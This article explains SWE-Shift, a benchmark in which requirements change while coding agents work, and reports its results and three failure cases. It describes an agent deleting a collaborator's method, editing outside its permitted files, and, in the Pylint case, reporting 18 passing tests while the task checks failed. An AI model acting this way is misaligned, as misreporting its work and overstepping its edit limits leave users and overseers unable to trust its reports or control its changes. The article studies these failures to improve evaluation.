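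SWE-Shift changes the active requirements while the agent is still working, whereas the coding benchmarks discussed earlier usually change them between turns. The agent starts on a real programming task, and the software saves the agent's files and conversation partway through. The agent then continues from that point twice, once undisturbed and once after a change, such as a collaborator editing the code, the user revising the goal, or a test result going out of date. The undisturbed run must meet the original requirements, and the changed run must meet those in force after the change, including any original ones that still apply. A run fails if it fails any check.

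The benchmark has 120 scenarios, each with the change at nine different points. All 17 systems succeeded less often after a change. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67.4% to 24.8%, and Claude Opus 5's from 53.8% to 16.1%. Stricter scoring may explain part of the drop, because runs with a change must pass additional checks on how the agent recovered and whether it looked at the new situation before editing. Huang and colleagues don't report how many runs failed only those checks.

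The researchers tried to help five of the systems by announcing the change, giving them a current view of the workspace and removing the earlier conversation. Together, these measures raised the share of cases in which both runs succeeded by 6.0 to 8.7 percentage points, but the share remained below 18%.

Detailed records are available for 24 scenarios attempted by GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent failed 20 of them after the change, but in nine of those its program passed the check of the programming task itself. A verifier that tested only the task would have reported success in all nine. The 24 scenarios include two of each type of change, so nine in 20 isn't an estimate of how often a task-only verifier would miss a failure in practice.

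### Three failures behind the code tests

In a task from Django, a web framework, the agent had to make the program cancel out two database changes when one adds an index and the other removes it. While the agent was working, a collaborator added a shared method that controls when such changes may be combined. The agent first used the method, then deleted it and wrote its own comparison. All 39 original tests passed because they didn't cover the shared method, but a separate check detected that it was missing. New requirements, N(t) in the earlier notation, can therefore come from someone else's edit as well as from a user's request, and the verifier needs a check for them from then on.

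In the case from Astropy, a library for astronomers, the agent was repairing how the program passes on documentation when a ledger of external operations showed that the task had been cancelled. One external operation had already been completed, so the agent ran the command that compensates for it, then read the ledger again and confirmed the result. The compensation was correct, but the agent failed the check that the workspace had been properly preserved.

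A check of the programming task also failed in this case, and the published record doesn't show whether the agent still had to finish the repair. If the cancellation withdrew the repair, the check was stale. In a similar case, the evaluator's message mentions a "cancelled collaborator delta", so perhaps only a collaborator's work was cancelled and the agent's own task was still active. The record has to show what a cancellation covers before anyone can tell which checks to retire.

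In the third case, the agent had to add a package called joblib to a version report in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The source of evidence about the task had switched to an outdated result. The agent restored the connection to the current source but edited the code without querying it. The edit was correct and the task check passed, but the run failed because the agent had not obtained current evidence before editing and had changed files outside the permitted area.

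No test of the final program could detect the missing query, because an agent that ran the query first might have produced the same files. The rule can still be useful, since an agent that edits based on outdated evidence may get the next task wrong. But none of the 17 systems succeeded in both runs of any scenario with outdated evidence, so they may not have been able to tell what was expected. The reference solutions show only that the scenarios can be completed with the same tools.

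The limits on editing can also be stricter than a user would want. In another scikit-learn scenario, the agent put joblib in the right place but failed because it had also added a test.

### What to record

The three cases require different records, in addition to the final files.

| Case | Requirement that the task tests don't cover | What must be on record |
|---|---|---|
| Django | Keep the collaborator's method | Who made each change, and the files just after the collaborator's edit |
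| Astropy | Compensate for the external operation and preserve the workspace | What was cancelled and when, the identifier and status of each external operation, and which file changes should remain |
| scikit-learn | Query current evidence before editing | The order of all queries and edits, and the source and version of each result |

The harness or the tools should keep these records, because an agent's own account may be incomplete. In a scenario from Pylint, a program that checks code for errors, GPT-5.6 Sol cited 18 passing tests in its final report, but the program failed both the original and the current task check. The available test command no longer covered what the task required.

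Huang and colleagues also record which version of the goal and of the verifier applies to each run. Without this record, an investigator who finds a failed check in the log can't tell whether the agent broke a rule that was in force or the verifier applied one that had been withdrawn. A complete log can show that the agent queried the current evidence before editing, but it can't show that the agent took the answer into account.
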